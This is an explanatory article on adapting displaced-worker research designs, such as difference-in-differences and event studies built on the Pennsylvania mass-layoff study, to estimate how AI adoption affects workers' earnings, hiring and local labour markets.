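# Measuring the causal effects of AI on workers with displaced worker research designs

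## How displaced worker studies measure the cost of job loss

Displaced worker studies, a branch of labour economics, estimate what people lose when an established job ends for reasons outside their control. Researchers identify workers whose employer closed or shed much of its staff, follow their pay for years before and after, and compare it with the pay of similar workers who kept their jobs. Economists can similarly study what happens to workers when employers bring in artificial intelligence (AI) software that does part of their work. The older designs are the natural place to start, although they suit AI less well than they suit factory closures.

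A *displaced worker* is someone who loses an established job because the employer closes, moves, lacks work or abolishes the position. People who quit or are fired for misconduct do not count. Official US statistics use a similar definition. Every two years since 1984, a household survey has asked people whether they lost or left a job in the previous three calendar years, and why. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024) classes people as displaced if they answer that their plant or company closed or moved, that there was not enough work, or that their position or shift was abolished. Those who had held the job for at least three years are "long-tenured". According to the Bureau's *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), 3.3 million long-tenured workers were displaced between January 2023 and December 2025, and 66.1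 percent of them were working again by January 2026.

The questionnaire does not list technology as a reason for job loss. Someone who lost a job because an AI system took over the work would probably answer "position abolished" or "insufficient work", as would many people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

### Four numbers and a subtraction

To measure what job loss cost displaced workers, rather than just count them, researchers need a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened to the same workers if they had not lost their jobs. Nobody can observe this, so researchers have to infer it from other people.

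The simplest method is *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change over time in a comparison group from the change in the affected group. For example, *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) compares Pennsylvanians displaced in the last quarter of 1981 with Pennsylvanians who stayed with one employer throughout. The figures are average annual earnings in 1987 dollars.

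| | 1974–79 | 1986 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced in late 1981 | $21,868 | $19,759 | −$2,108 |
| Stably employed | $24,672 | $27,767 | +$3,095 |
| Gap | −$2,804 | −$8,008 | −$5,203 |

The estimated cost of displacement in 1986 is $5,203 a year, nearly a quarter of these workers' previous earnings. The standard error is $618, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about $4,000 to $6,400. Some figures are off by a dollar, presumably because of rounding.

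Simpler comparisons badly misestimate the loss. The displaced workers' own earnings fell by only $2,108, but that figure leaves out the raises they would have had. Measured from 1981, the year of the layoff, their earnings fell by about $500, because their pay had already dropped by then. The raw gap between the groups in 1986, $8,008, overstates the loss because $2,804 of it already existed in the 1970s.

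The subtraction measures a causal effect only under *parallel trends*, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) gives a formal definition, which for two groups amounts to

$$E(Y_1^0 - Y_0^0 \mid A=1) = E(Y_1^0 - Y_0^0 \mid A=0)$$

Here $A=1$ denotes displaced workers and $A=0$ comparison workers. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after, and the superscript 0 means "if displacement had not happened". The groups can start at different levels of pay, as these two did. Their pay only needs to have changed by the same amount without displacement. The design also requires *no anticipation*, which means that earnings in the "before" period have not yet responded to the coming event.

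Jacobson and colleagues defended parallel trends by showing that the gap between the groups held roughly steady in the years before the layoffs. This common defence is good evidence but not proof. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out that parallel trends before an event do not guarantee parallel trends after it, because the groups may then diverge for some unrelated reason. This could have happened in Pennsylvania, where displaced workers came somewhat more often from the western half of the state. The recession of the early 1980s hit much harder there, and some of these workers might have fallen behind even if they had kept their jobs.

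### The Pennsylvania study

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) set the pattern for this literature. Its main result is a long-term earnings loss averaging 25 percent per year. The companion article with the four numbers above uses the same Pennsylvania records, and an earlier working-paper version, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), explains the reasoning in more detail.

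The records came from the state's unemployment insurance system, which requires employers to report each employee's earnings every quarter so that the state can calculate taxes and benefits. The economists took a 5 percent sample of the workforce from 1974 to 1986 and added each firm's size, growth, industry and location. This produced *linked employer-employee data*, records that follow individual workers over time and identify each employer they work for. Such records do not depend on anyone's memory, and they show whether the firm was shrinking when a worker left, but not why the worker left. This dataset also had no information on schooling or occupation.

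The data did not record why workers left their firms, so the study used sample rules to select those who had probably been laid off. Each worker had to have at least six years with the same firm by the start of 1980, because people with that much tenure rarely quit. Jacobson put the quit rate at about 2 percent a year for Pittsburgh-area workers with four or more years in the job. Workers also had to be born between 1930 and 1959, which ruled out early retirement. The firm had to have at least 50 employees in 1979, and its employment in the year after the worker left had to be at least 30 percent below its late-1970s peak. The usual research definition of a *mass layoff*, a large, sudden fall in one employer's workforce, comes from this rule, although a firm that shrank over several years could also qualify under the original version.

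Jacobson and colleagues limited their sample to workers who had some wage or salary income in every calendar year, because a zero in the Pennsylvania records could mean unemployment, a move to Ohio or a new business. This rule excluded the roughly 25 percent of long-serving leavers who never showed earnings again. Including them would have made the estimated losses about 15 percentage points larger. The well-known estimate of a 25 percent earnings loss therefore covers only people who went on working in the state.

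That left 6,435 displaced workers. The comparison group was workers with the same tenure who stayed with a single employer through at least 1986. Researchers have since disputed this choice, and *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers* (2016) is one of the papers on the question. The two groups looked similar in age and earnings. The median displaced worker was 37 in 1979, a year younger than the median stayer, and earned about 5 percent less.

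### The event-study equation

The four-number calculation uses one group of layoffs and two periods. To use every layoff from 1980 to 1986 and trace the loss quarter by quarter, the economists estimated an *event study*, a set of difference-in-differences estimates, one for each period before and after the event:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + x_{it}\beta + \sum_{k \geq -m} D_{it}^{k}\,\delta_k + \varepsilon_{it}$$

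- $y_{it}$ is what worker $i$ earned in quarter $t$.
- $\alpha_i$ is the worker effect, one number per person. It soaks up everything permanent about that person, seen or unseen, including the lower pay that displaced workers had to begin with.
- $\gamma_t$ is the time effect, one number per quarter, the same for everybody. It captures booms and recessions, and the comparison workers do most of the work of pinning it down.
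- $x_{it}\beta$ adjusts for age and sex, so that a 28-year-old's expected raises can differ from a 48-year-old's.
- $D_{it}^{k}$ is an indicator that equals 1 if, in quarter $t$, worker $i$ is exactly $k$ quarters past separation, and 0 otherwise. Negative values of $k$ are quarters before it. For comparison workers every indicator is always 0.
- $\delta_k$ is the answer: the effect of displacement on earnings $k$ quarters after (or before) the job ended.
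- $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever is left over.

Many later studies use the same equation with years instead of quarters. With one affected group, one period before job loss and one after, and no adjustment for age and sex, the equation reduces to the subtraction in the table.

The estimates depend heavily on two choices in the equation. The first is setting $m$ to 20, which assumes that displacement has no effect on earnings more than five years before it happens. Those early years are the baseline for every estimated effect, and they are available only because the records start in 1974 and the first layoffs came in 1980. The second choice is to pool workers displaced at different times. A single $\delta_{12}$ assumes the same effect for a worker displaced in 1981 and observed in 1984 as for one displaced in 1982 and observed in 1985. That seems reasonable for steelworkers displaced a year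 apart, but much less so for workers displaced by AI systems, which change so much from one year to the next. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) note in *Difference-in-Differences Designs* that practice becomes ad hoc once studies go beyond the simple two-group, two-period case.

### What happened to earnings

Plotted in order, the $\delta_k$ show earnings dipping before separation, dropping sharply afterward, and then partly recovering. Earnings began to fall below their expected path about three years before separation and were about $1,000 below it by the last quarter in the old job. Temporary layoffs account for around half of that early decline, and cuts in hours or real wages may explain the rest. The loss was $9,676 in the first year after separation, or 39.6 percent of 1979 earnings, and still $6,575 in the fifth year, or 26.9 percent (rounded in the paper to "approximately 25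 percent"). There was little sign of further recovery after the third year. By then the shortfall came almost entirely from lower earnings in new jobs rather than from unemployment, though why those earnings stay low is disputed.

The dip in earnings before separation violates the no-anticipation condition in any study that uses the last year in the job as its baseline. Jacobson and colleagues calculated that their estimate of the loss would have been nearly 50 percent lower if they had used only one year of earnings from before the separation. Anyone studying AI faces the same problem if an employer freezes raises or overtime a year or two before introducing the system.

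The estimates also depend on which workers are used for comparison. The estimated loss shrank by about 20 percent when displaced workers were compared only with people who kept their jobs in the same distressed firms, because those people's earnings had suffered too. This narrower comparison isolates the cost of the separation itself, while the broader one also captures the effects of the events that led to it.

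Workers displaced from finance, insurance and real estate had a fifth-year loss of 3.5 percent compared with all stayers. Compared with stayers in their own industries, the loss was about 25 percent, because finance was growing and the workers who stayed benefited. So the office workers in the sample had either the smallest losses or fairly typical ones, depending on the comparison group.

### Why closures and mass layoffs

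Displaced worker studies use closures and mass layoffs because these end many people's jobs at once, on a date visible in payroll records, for reasons that have little to do with any one worker. Most other job endings have a problem of *selection*. Employers tend to let go of people who are doing badly, and people who are doing well tend to leave for something better, so the leavers' pay would have changed differently over time from the stayers' even if nobody had left.

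Jacobson and colleagues explained that selection biases the long-run estimate when firms lay off workers whose poor performance is lasting. Suppose a firm dismisses people who have just had a bad year. If their poor performance is temporary, their pay would have recovered anyway. Under fairly standard statistical assumptions, the resulting bias then fades after separation at the same pace as it built up before. A bias that is absent more than three years before the layoff is therefore gone three years after it, and the long-run estimate is not affected. If the poor performance is lasting, their pay would have stayed low in the old job too, and the equation wrongly attributes the low pay to the layoff.

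Employers can choose whom to lay off when they cut 30 percent of their workforce, but not when they close completely. In the Pennsylvania data, displaced workers' earnings had been falling behind those of colleagues in the same firm before the mass layoff, which suggests that people who had already been through temporary layoffs were the most likely to lose their jobs permanently. Still, the size of the event clearly matters. Long-serving workers who left firms without a mass layoff had an initial earnings drop about half as large, and their earnings recovered within three to five years, though that group probably contains more people who left by choice.

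Flaaen, Shapiro and Sorkin, in *Reconsidering the Consequences of Worker Displacements*, tested whether workers who leave during a mass layoff leave because of it. They linked payroll records to a survey that asked people why their jobs had ended. When a firm was contracting by 30 percent or more, only 55 percent of those leaving gave a reason such as layoff, bankruptcy or slack work. The others gave reasons such as taking another job, retirement or illness. But someone who expects to lose their job and finds a new one first will report a quit. So the economists compared how often people gave each reason at shrinking firms and at stable ones, and attributed the excess at shrinking firms to the contraction. By this method, they estimated that the contraction caused about 85 percent of the separations, and the earnings losses were close to those estimated from payroll records alone.

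The same study shows how much the 30 percent rule leaves out. Only 28 percent of the separations that workers attributed to distress took place in a mass layoff. The design therefore gives a fairly clean estimate for a minority of displaced workers and misses most job losses that happen a few at a time.

Later researchers have tightened the rule. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, required a firm with at least 50 employees to shrink by 30 to 99 percent over two years. The firm also could not have grown sharply just beforehand or recovered the year after. The 99 percent ceiling excludes firms that seem to vanish only because their identification number changed.

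Estimates of the long-run loss vary with the period and the state of the economy. Davis and von Wachter measured the present value of the earnings US men lost over 20 years after a mass layoff. They found that the loss equaled 1.4 years of previous earnings if unemployment was below 6 percent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) estimated that workers displaced in Washington State around the Great Recession earned 16 percent less than the comparison group five years later.

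### From a closed plant to AI

Discussions of AI and jobs often conflate three concepts that a study has to distinguish. *AI exposure* is a score for the extent to which an occupation's tasks could be done, or are being done, with AI. It does not show that any given employer uses AI. *AI adoption* is actual use by a given worker or employer. *AI-caused displacement* is a job loss that, without AI, would not have happened or would have happened at a different time.

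Two call centres in the same city might employ agents who do the same work and have the same AI exposure score. The first installs a chatbot and lays nobody off, but stops replacing people who leave. The second does not use AI and closes after losing its largest client to a rival that does. AI displaces workers only at the second call centre, even though only the first adopted it. A study that sorted workers by exposure would not distinguish between the two groups, and one that sorted them by their own employer's adoption would put the displaced agents in the comparison group.

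Employers' explanations for job cuts are not enough to establish whether AI caused them. Employers cited AI for 116,175 of the job cuts they announced in the first eight months of 2026, about 22 percent of the total and more than for any other reason, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). This count covers planned cuts and relies on the reasons employers give. A company that hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to blame AI, and one that replaces staff with software may prefer not to mention it.

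The event-study equation measures time from a quarter numbered zero, when the event happens, and that quarter is hard to choose for AI. A plant shuts on a particular day, but a firm may start with a few employees trying a chatbot on their own, buy licences a year later and reorganise a department the year after that. Depending on which of these moments the researcher picks, the same fall in pay appears as an effect of AI or as an earlier trend.

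The design also needs an event with a single cause. When a factory closes, the researcher can treat the closure and whatever caused it as one event, as the Pennsylvania study did. A firm that adopts AI may also be cutting costs, changing managers or losing customers in the same quarter, and $\delta_k$ will then include the effects of those changes as well as the effect of AI.

Finding suitable comparison workers is the hardest part, because the equation assumes that $\gamma_t$ describes earnings in a world without the event. A steelworks closing near Pittsburgh had little effect on pay in Philadelphia, but AI reaches many employers at once and can change pay and hiring even at firms that have not adopted it. Relative to a world without AI, the estimated loss is too small if AI lowers the comparison workers' earnings, because $\gamma_t$ absorbs part of the harm, and too large if AI raises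 them.

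## Choosing which effect of AI to estimate

Asking what AI is doing to workers raises at least five questions, and no single research design answers them all. Suppose an insurer buys software that settles routine claims. It lays off some of its claims handlers, keeps the others and cancels its next intake of trainees. The laid-off handlers apply to other insurers, some of which are buying the same software. A study of the laid-off handlers might find a large loss, while a study of everyone on the insurer's payroll that year might find no effect, and neither would include the people who would have been hired as trainees.

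| Question | Whom to follow | Whom to compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| What does an AI-related layoff cost the people laid off? | Workers displaced by AI | Similar workers who kept their jobs |
| Does it cost more than another layoff? | Workers displaced by AI | Similar workers displaced at the same time for other reasons |
| What does an employer's AI adoption do to its existing workers? | Everyone on the payroll at adoption, including those who later leave | Workers at similar employers that have not adopted |
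| What does AI do to people who are never hired? | Groups of likely recruits, such as new graduates in one subject | Earlier graduates in that subject, and graduates in less exposed ones |
| What does AI do to the whole labour market? | Entire regions or industries | Regions or industries with less AI, plus a model of what they have in common |

### The cost of an AI layoff

Researchers can use the Pennsylvania design almost unchanged to answer the question about laid-off workers, once they have decided which layoffs to attribute to AI. The result is an average over people who lost their jobs and doesn't measure how many there were, so an average earnings loss of 20 percent could come from two hundred claims handlers or two million.

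To find out whether AI layoffs reduce workers' earnings more than other layoffs do, a researcher estimates the earnings loss from each kind and subtracts one from the other. The difference can help a government decide whether workers displaced by AI need help that other displaced workers do not, but it does not measure the harm done by AI layoffs. If both kinds of layoff reduce earnings by 20 percent, the difference is zero.

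Workers displaced by AI could fare better or worse than workers displaced for other reasons. A claims handler whose employer goes bankrupt can apply to other insurers, but one replaced by software may find that other insurers want the software too. But Holzer (2024), in *Job Loss, Displacement and AI*, suggests that AI may affect college graduates more than earlier automation did, and that graduates may adjust faster.

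AI layoffs have to be compared with other layoffs from the same period. Davis and von Wachter estimated that losses were about twice as large for workers laid off when unemployment was high. If most AI layoffs happened in good years and most of the other layoffs in recessions, the losses from AI layoffs could look half as large just because unemployment was lower.

Matching on occupation also changes which effect is estimated. A claims handler who loses a job in 2026 because their employer went bankrupt looks for work in the same AI-affected market as one replaced by software. Any damage AI has done to that market therefore cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the effect of the reason for the layoff. Comparing claims handlers with laid-off plumbers would keep the market damage in the estimate, along with the effects of every other difference between the two occupations.

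### How a zero average can hide serious losses

*Incumbents* are the workers a firm already employs when it adopts AI, whether they later stay or leave. The average effect of adoption on them is natural to estimate but easy to misread.

Imagine an employer with 1,000 incumbents who all earn $50,000. In a normal year 10 percent of them leave, and in the year after adoption 14 percent do. The extra leavers, 4 percent of the workforce, earn 20 percent less than they would have without AI. The 86 percent who stay earn 1 percent more, perhaps because the software makes them more productive. Assume that adoption makes no difference to the 10 percent who would have left anyway. The average effect is

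$$0.04 \times (-20\%) + 0.86 \times (+1\%) + 0.10 \times 0\% = -0.8\% + 0.86\% = +0.06\%$$

Forty people lose $10,000 each and 860 gain $500 each. The average incumbent gains $30 a year, too little for any realistic study to distinguish from zero.

Estimating the average effect more precisely would not solve this problem. If a study ruled out an average earnings loss of more than 1 percent, 4 percent of workers could still have lost a quarter of their earnings, even if nobody else gained anything. Danish studies of AI adoption have found average effects near zero. These findings are good evidence against large losses for most workers, but much weaker evidence against large losses for a few.

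Analyzing incumbents who stayed and those who left separately does not solve the problem, because adoption affected who stayed and who left. Of the 140 leavers, 100 would have left anyway, and nobody can tell which 100. The average effect of adoption across all 140 is a loss of 5.7 percent, which badly understates the loss to the 40 who left because of adoption. The stayers are also a selected group. If the employer let its lowest-paid workers go, average pay among the stayers would rise even if no one's pay changed.

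It is better to keep all 1,000 in the sample and add outcomes that average earnings do not capture, such as the share who have left the employer and the share whose earnings have fallen by more than, say, 15 percent. In the example, both shares would rise by about 4 percentage points relative to the comparison group, and the researcher would not have to guess who left because of AI.

The length of the follow-up also matters. If the same separation rates continued for three years, 9.3 percent of the original workforce would have left jobs they would have kept without AI, and 63.6 percent would remain. If the extra leavers' losses also lasted, the average effect would be about −1.2 percent. A study of this employer would find no effect after one year but might find a loss after three.

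Even a careful estimate applies only to the employers studied, which so far are early adopters of AI. A Brookings review of research on AI and jobs, written when fewer than one-fifth of US firms reported using AI, cautions that findings from early adopters may not apply to other firms. Firms that adopt first may have the most to gain from AI, or the managers best able to redesign jobs around it.

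### People who are never hired

A displaced worker study covers only people who already had a job, and usually only those who had held it for some time. In Davis and von Wachter's study, the men who met the rules on age, tenure and firm size made up 31 to 36 percent of male workers aged 50 or younger in the industries covered. Relaxing the rules would bring in more workers, but the study would still miss people who were never hired, such as someone who would have taken the trainee job that the insurer cancelled.

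An employer can shrink substantially without laying anyone off. If 10 percent of a 1,000-person workforce leaves each year and the employer stops hiring, 656 workers remain after four years. Employment is then 34 percent below its peak, enough to count as a mass layoff under the original Pennsylvania rule. A researcher applying that rule would classify people who left by choice as displaced and would miss the people who would otherwise have been hired, because they never appeared on the payroll.

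This may be happening on a large scale. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026) write in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

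The 1.5 million is the gap between about 31.9 million actual jobs and the 33.4 million there would be if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path. Using that path as the counterfactual assumes that nothing except AI has changed since 2019. Much else has changed, so the gap is not an estimate of AI's effect. The report cautions that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may explain part of it. A second finding is more closely tied to AI. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it barely changed. But those industries may also have hired most freely in 2021 and 2022, which would raise the average.

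To study missing hires, researchers have to follow groups instead of individuals. *Graduating Into Disruption*, a 2026 working paper by Orr, Tucker and Warren, follows college majors. The economists first record which occupations each major's recent graduates entered before generative AI spread. They combine these with scores for how far AI could do each occupation's tasks, which gives each major an exposure score that later AI adoption cannot have influenced. They then test whether outcomes worsened more from one graduating class to the next in the highly exposed majors. In the version that the Census Bureau released in September, initial employment falls by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13 percent for the most exposed graduates. Part of the fall in earnings comes from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors. Some of the people missing from white-collar payrolls are therefore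 working elsewhere for less, and a count of missing jobs would not measure their lost earnings.

Unlike the Pennsylvania study, this design can't compare workers' earnings with their own earlier earnings, because new graduates have hardly any. The researcher has to assume instead that the class of 2025 in a given major would have done about as well as the class of 2021, apart from changes that affected other majors too. That assumption fails if stronger students have started to avoid computer science.

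Another approach is to count hires directly. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), also a Census working paper, uses employer records grouped by industry and state. In the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12 percent in the most AI-exposed fifth of these groups and held steady in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce it is measured against had shrunk. If a firm that hired 20 people a year into a workforce of 100 now hires 17.6 into a workforce of 88, its hiring rate is still 20 percent.

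The same paper includes evidence that complicates the AI explanation. Some of its estimates suggest that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, and it attributes up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment to monetary policy. But when ChatGPT came out, hiring of young people to replace workers who left dropped abruptly relative to hiring of older workers in the same industries, which slow trends and interest rates don't easily explain. Payroll records also show young workers falling behind in occupations exposed to AI.

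Remote work is a serious rival explanation because much of the screen-based work that AI can do can also be done from home. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* describes a study with that finding. Yannick Schindler, one of the study's co-authors, says that AI may still matter for junior hiring but that the evidence suggests it was not the main cause of the decline. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs occupations that are easy to do from home but hard for AI, or the reverse, and few occupations fit either description.

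Holzer proposes starting from employers instead. A researcher would identify the firms that AI affects, then use unemployment insurance records to see which groups of workers those firms hire, keep and displace, and follow each group's employment and earnings in a single study. The records would also show a drop in hiring, but not who would otherwise have been hired, so measuring those people's losses would still require something like the comparison of graduating classes.

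### When layoffs change the comparison group's pay

AI can distort these comparisons by changing the comparison workers' pay. Layoffs are one way this happens, because displaced workers may compete with the comparison workers for jobs. Economists call such effects on people outside the affected group *spillovers*.

Let $Y(d,p)$ be a worker's earnings when a share $p$ of the workers in that market have been displaced by AI, with $d=1$ if this worker is one of them and $d=0$ if not. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a displaced worker study estimates

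$$Y(1,p)-Y(0,p) = \underbrace{[Y(1,p)-Y(0,0)]}_{\text{loss compared with no layoffs}} - \underbrace{[Y(0,p)-Y(0,0)]}_{\text{effect on comparison workers}}$$

with each term averaged over workers. Say the laid-off claims handlers earn 20 percent less than they would have if there had been no layoffs. If they take shifts and promotions from handlers at other insurers, whose earnings fall by 3 percent, the study will put the loss at 17 percent. If the other insurers instead win customers from the one that cut its staff, and their handlers earn 3 percent more, it will put the loss at 23 percent. A larger sample does not help, because the bias comes from the choice of comparison workers.

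In *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs*, Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg (2017) measured the spillovers from large layoffs at German plants in sectors that sell beyond their own region. Each plant cut at least 500 jobs. Before the layoffs, the average plant employed 8,123 people and paid 27 percent more than the typical local plant. They compared the districts with these layoffs to districts that had a similar mix of industries and had been growing at a similar rate.

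The average layoff removed about 1,700 jobs, or 1.9 percent of the district's employment. Four years later the district had lost more than 3,000 jobs, or 3.7 percent. About 35 percent of that loss was in plants that had not had the mass layoff, and most of the rest was presumably the original plant continuing to shrink. Employment at the other plants did not begin to fall until a year after the layoff, which is some evidence that the same shock was not simply causing their losses too.

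Gathmann and colleagues set out a model in which a large layoff can make other local plants shrink or grow. These plants lose nearby customers and suppliers, and some of the productivity that comes from being near other firms, but they can hire more cheaply if local wages fall. In Germany local wages did not fall, so the other plants did not get this benefit. The losses were heaviest at plants in the same broad industry as the one that made the cuts, and a researcher matching on industry and location would look for comparison workers at those plants.

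Individual workers were harmed much less than one would expect from the number of lost jobs. People employed in the district at the time of the layoff were only 0.8 percentage points less likely to have a job four years later. Those under 50 were hardly affected, because they moved to jobs elsewhere and fewer people moved in. Those over 50 seldom moved, and they were 3.4 points less likely to have a job. A study of displaced workers that drew its comparison group from the same district could therefore understate employment losses by a few points for older workers, but would be nearly unbiased for younger ones.

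### The whole labour market

Comparing districts solves part of the problem, since a district's total includes a layoff's effects on the neighbours. But the comparison cannot detect effects that reach every district. If AI lowers pay by 5 percent in districts that use it heavily and by 2 percent everywhere else, the comparison shows a fall of 3 percentage points. It misses the 2 points common to all districts, which only a model or some further assumption can recover. This hardly mattered with German factories, because each district was small compared with the country, but it matters with AI because no district is untouched.

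A second difficulty is that new firms may take time to hire. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that technology can cut jobs at existing firms well before new firms have hired many people, so statistics overstate displacement for years. Between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, US firms in their first year as employers added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while all older firms together lost nearly a million a year. A study of only the older firms would have found employment falling, although total employment grew by about 1.8 million jobs a year. Firms cannot have a net loss of jobs in their first year as employers, so this pattern does not prove that computers created the new work.

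Esposito and Zhang also found no relation between AI exposure and jobs created or lost at US workplaces through the first quarter of 2026, among either new or existing employers. Their model predicts this result when adoption is gradual, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

### From a few layoffs to many

Spillovers also make it risky to predict the effect of many AI layoffs by scaling up the loss measured from a few. In the notation above, a study run when $p$ is tiny estimates the loss at that $p$. If AI later displaces one worker in twenty, both the loss and the effect on everyone else may be different. Gathmann and colleagues note that two studies of smaller plant closures found no spillovers, which they attribute to the size of the closures. The first AI layoffs might likewise have no detectable effect on anyone else's pay, and that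 would be weak evidence about the effects of a large wave.

The loss per person can also vary a lot. Davis and von Wachter found that, in an average year, displacement reduced the present value of a man's future earnings by 12 percent, but the loss was nearly twice as large in recessions as in expansions. If 100,000 workers each lose 1.4 years of earnings, the total loss is 140,000 years of earnings. Scaling that up to a million workers gives 1.4 million years, but if unemployment has risen enough for each worker to lose 2.8 years, the true total is 2.8 million.

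That calculation is a warning rather than a forecast, because the doubling comes from recessions, when employers of every kind stop hiring. AI could displace a million office workers while hospitals and builders are short of staff. Davis and von Wachter did not isolate the effect of the number of people laid off. Researchers also can't rely on a standard model of job search to estimate that effect, because the models that Davis and von Wachter tested produced losses less than a quarter as large as the real ones, and those losses hardly changed with the state of the economy.

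A large wave of AI layoffs could also do less damage than the recession figures imply if the layoffs are gradual or geographically spread out. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden improvement in AI immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent. The same improvement spread over seven years cuts them by only about a quarter of a percent, and hours recover after roughly seven years. Brookings points out that many exposed jobs, such as office administration, are not especially concentrated in particular places, so displaced workers may find plenty of openings nearby. Those openings will help a former claims handler only if they are in work that he or she can get, which the local unemployment rate does not measure.

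## Deciding which layoffs and workplace changes count as AI events

To estimate any of these effects, a researcher needs a list of AI events and a date for each. Suppose the insurer advertises in March 2025 for an engineer to connect claims software to its records. It buys the software in June, and claims handlers start using it in October. In February 2026 the chief executive tells investors that AI will let the company run with fewer people. The insurer files a legal notice of layoffs in May, and the handlers leave in August. Any of these six dates could be quarter zero, and they span seventeen months.

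| AI event | Captures | Misses | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's stated reason | Publicised cuts, mostly at large firms | Quiet layoffs, unfilled vacancies | Payroll records; later adverts for the same jobs |
| Worker's stated reason | Small layoffs, and ones the employer explains differently | Causes the worker could not see | Answers from colleagues in the same layoff |
| Legal layoff notice | Large layoffs, with a site and a date | Layoffs below the legal threshold | The firm's statements to investors |
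| Survey of adoption | AI use with or without job cuts | The exact start date, and often how many staff use it | Software usage logs |
| Jump in spending | Large purchases | Cheap subscriptions, AI added to existing software | Invoices |
| Adverts for staff to integrate AI | Firms building their own systems | Firms that buy finished products | Whether anyone filled the post |
| Rollout date of a tool | Who got access, and when | Earlier unofficial use; access without use | Software usage logs |

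### Reasons that employers announce

The Challenger, Gray & Christmas count of announced job cuts that employers attribute to AI has kept rising since August. It reached 120,136 through September 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*) and 142,393 through November, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). The cuts attributed to AI through November were 21 percent of all announced cuts (Giella, 2026).

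AI's share of job cuts rose from just under 5 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, partly because other cuts fell. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 cuts of all kinds through November, compared with 1,170,821 a year earlier. Government accounted for more than half of that drop. If the overall total had stayed the same, AI's share in 2026 would have been about 12 percent.

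The monthly figures are very uneven. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, up from only about 1,300 in October, according to the Challenger figures in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Much of the increase may come from Procter & Gamble's November announcement that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Blumenfeld lists consumer products as the industry with the most cuts that month (16,807) and Ohio, where the company is based, as the state with the most (15,790). A study that took November 2026 as quarter zero would start measuring losses years before some of these workers leave.

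Announcements also cover few of the people who lose jobs. Employers cited AI for about 72,000 cuts from 2023 through 2025, while the government's household survey found 7.4 million displaced workers in those three years. That ratio of about 1 percent is a poor estimate of AI's true share, because most small layoffs never make the news and some announced cuts never happen. But a researcher who relies on announcements will put nearly every displaced worker in the "not AI" group, including any who lost their jobs because of AI but whose employers didn't say so.

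### Layoff notices in New York

Layoff notices have firmer dates. Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) laws require employers to give advance notice of large layoffs, and since March 2025 New York's form has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation". An employer that ticks it then specifies AI or another technology, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State*.

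In nearly a year, New York received more than 750 WARN notices from 162 employers, covering almost 28,300 workers. No employer gave AI as a reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported that this was still true in May. If employers had attributed the same share of these layoffs to AI as they did of job cuts announced nationally in 2025, the total would have been about 1,300. Zero is surprisingly low, even though a few big employers make most of the AI announcements and one state could miss them by chance.

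The wording of the form may explain part of the result. National Law Review points out that New York added the checkbox without amending the underlying statute, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure whether AI has to be the only cause of the layoff or a contributing one, and which software counts as "automation".

The notices also leave out many layoffs. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) gives the thresholds for a mass layoff: 250 full-time employees within 30 days, or 25 if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce. An employer with 600 people at one site could therefore lay off 190 of them in a month without filing. Employers generally have to file 90 days ahead, so a worker may start looking for another job, or leave for one, months before the recorded layoff.

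### Why employers overstate or understate AI

The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) argues that companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role in layoffs. Investors like to hear that AI is cutting costs, but customers, unions and politicians may react badly to the same news. Sarah Rodehorst, the chief executive of Onwards HR, describes a "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI in the company's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

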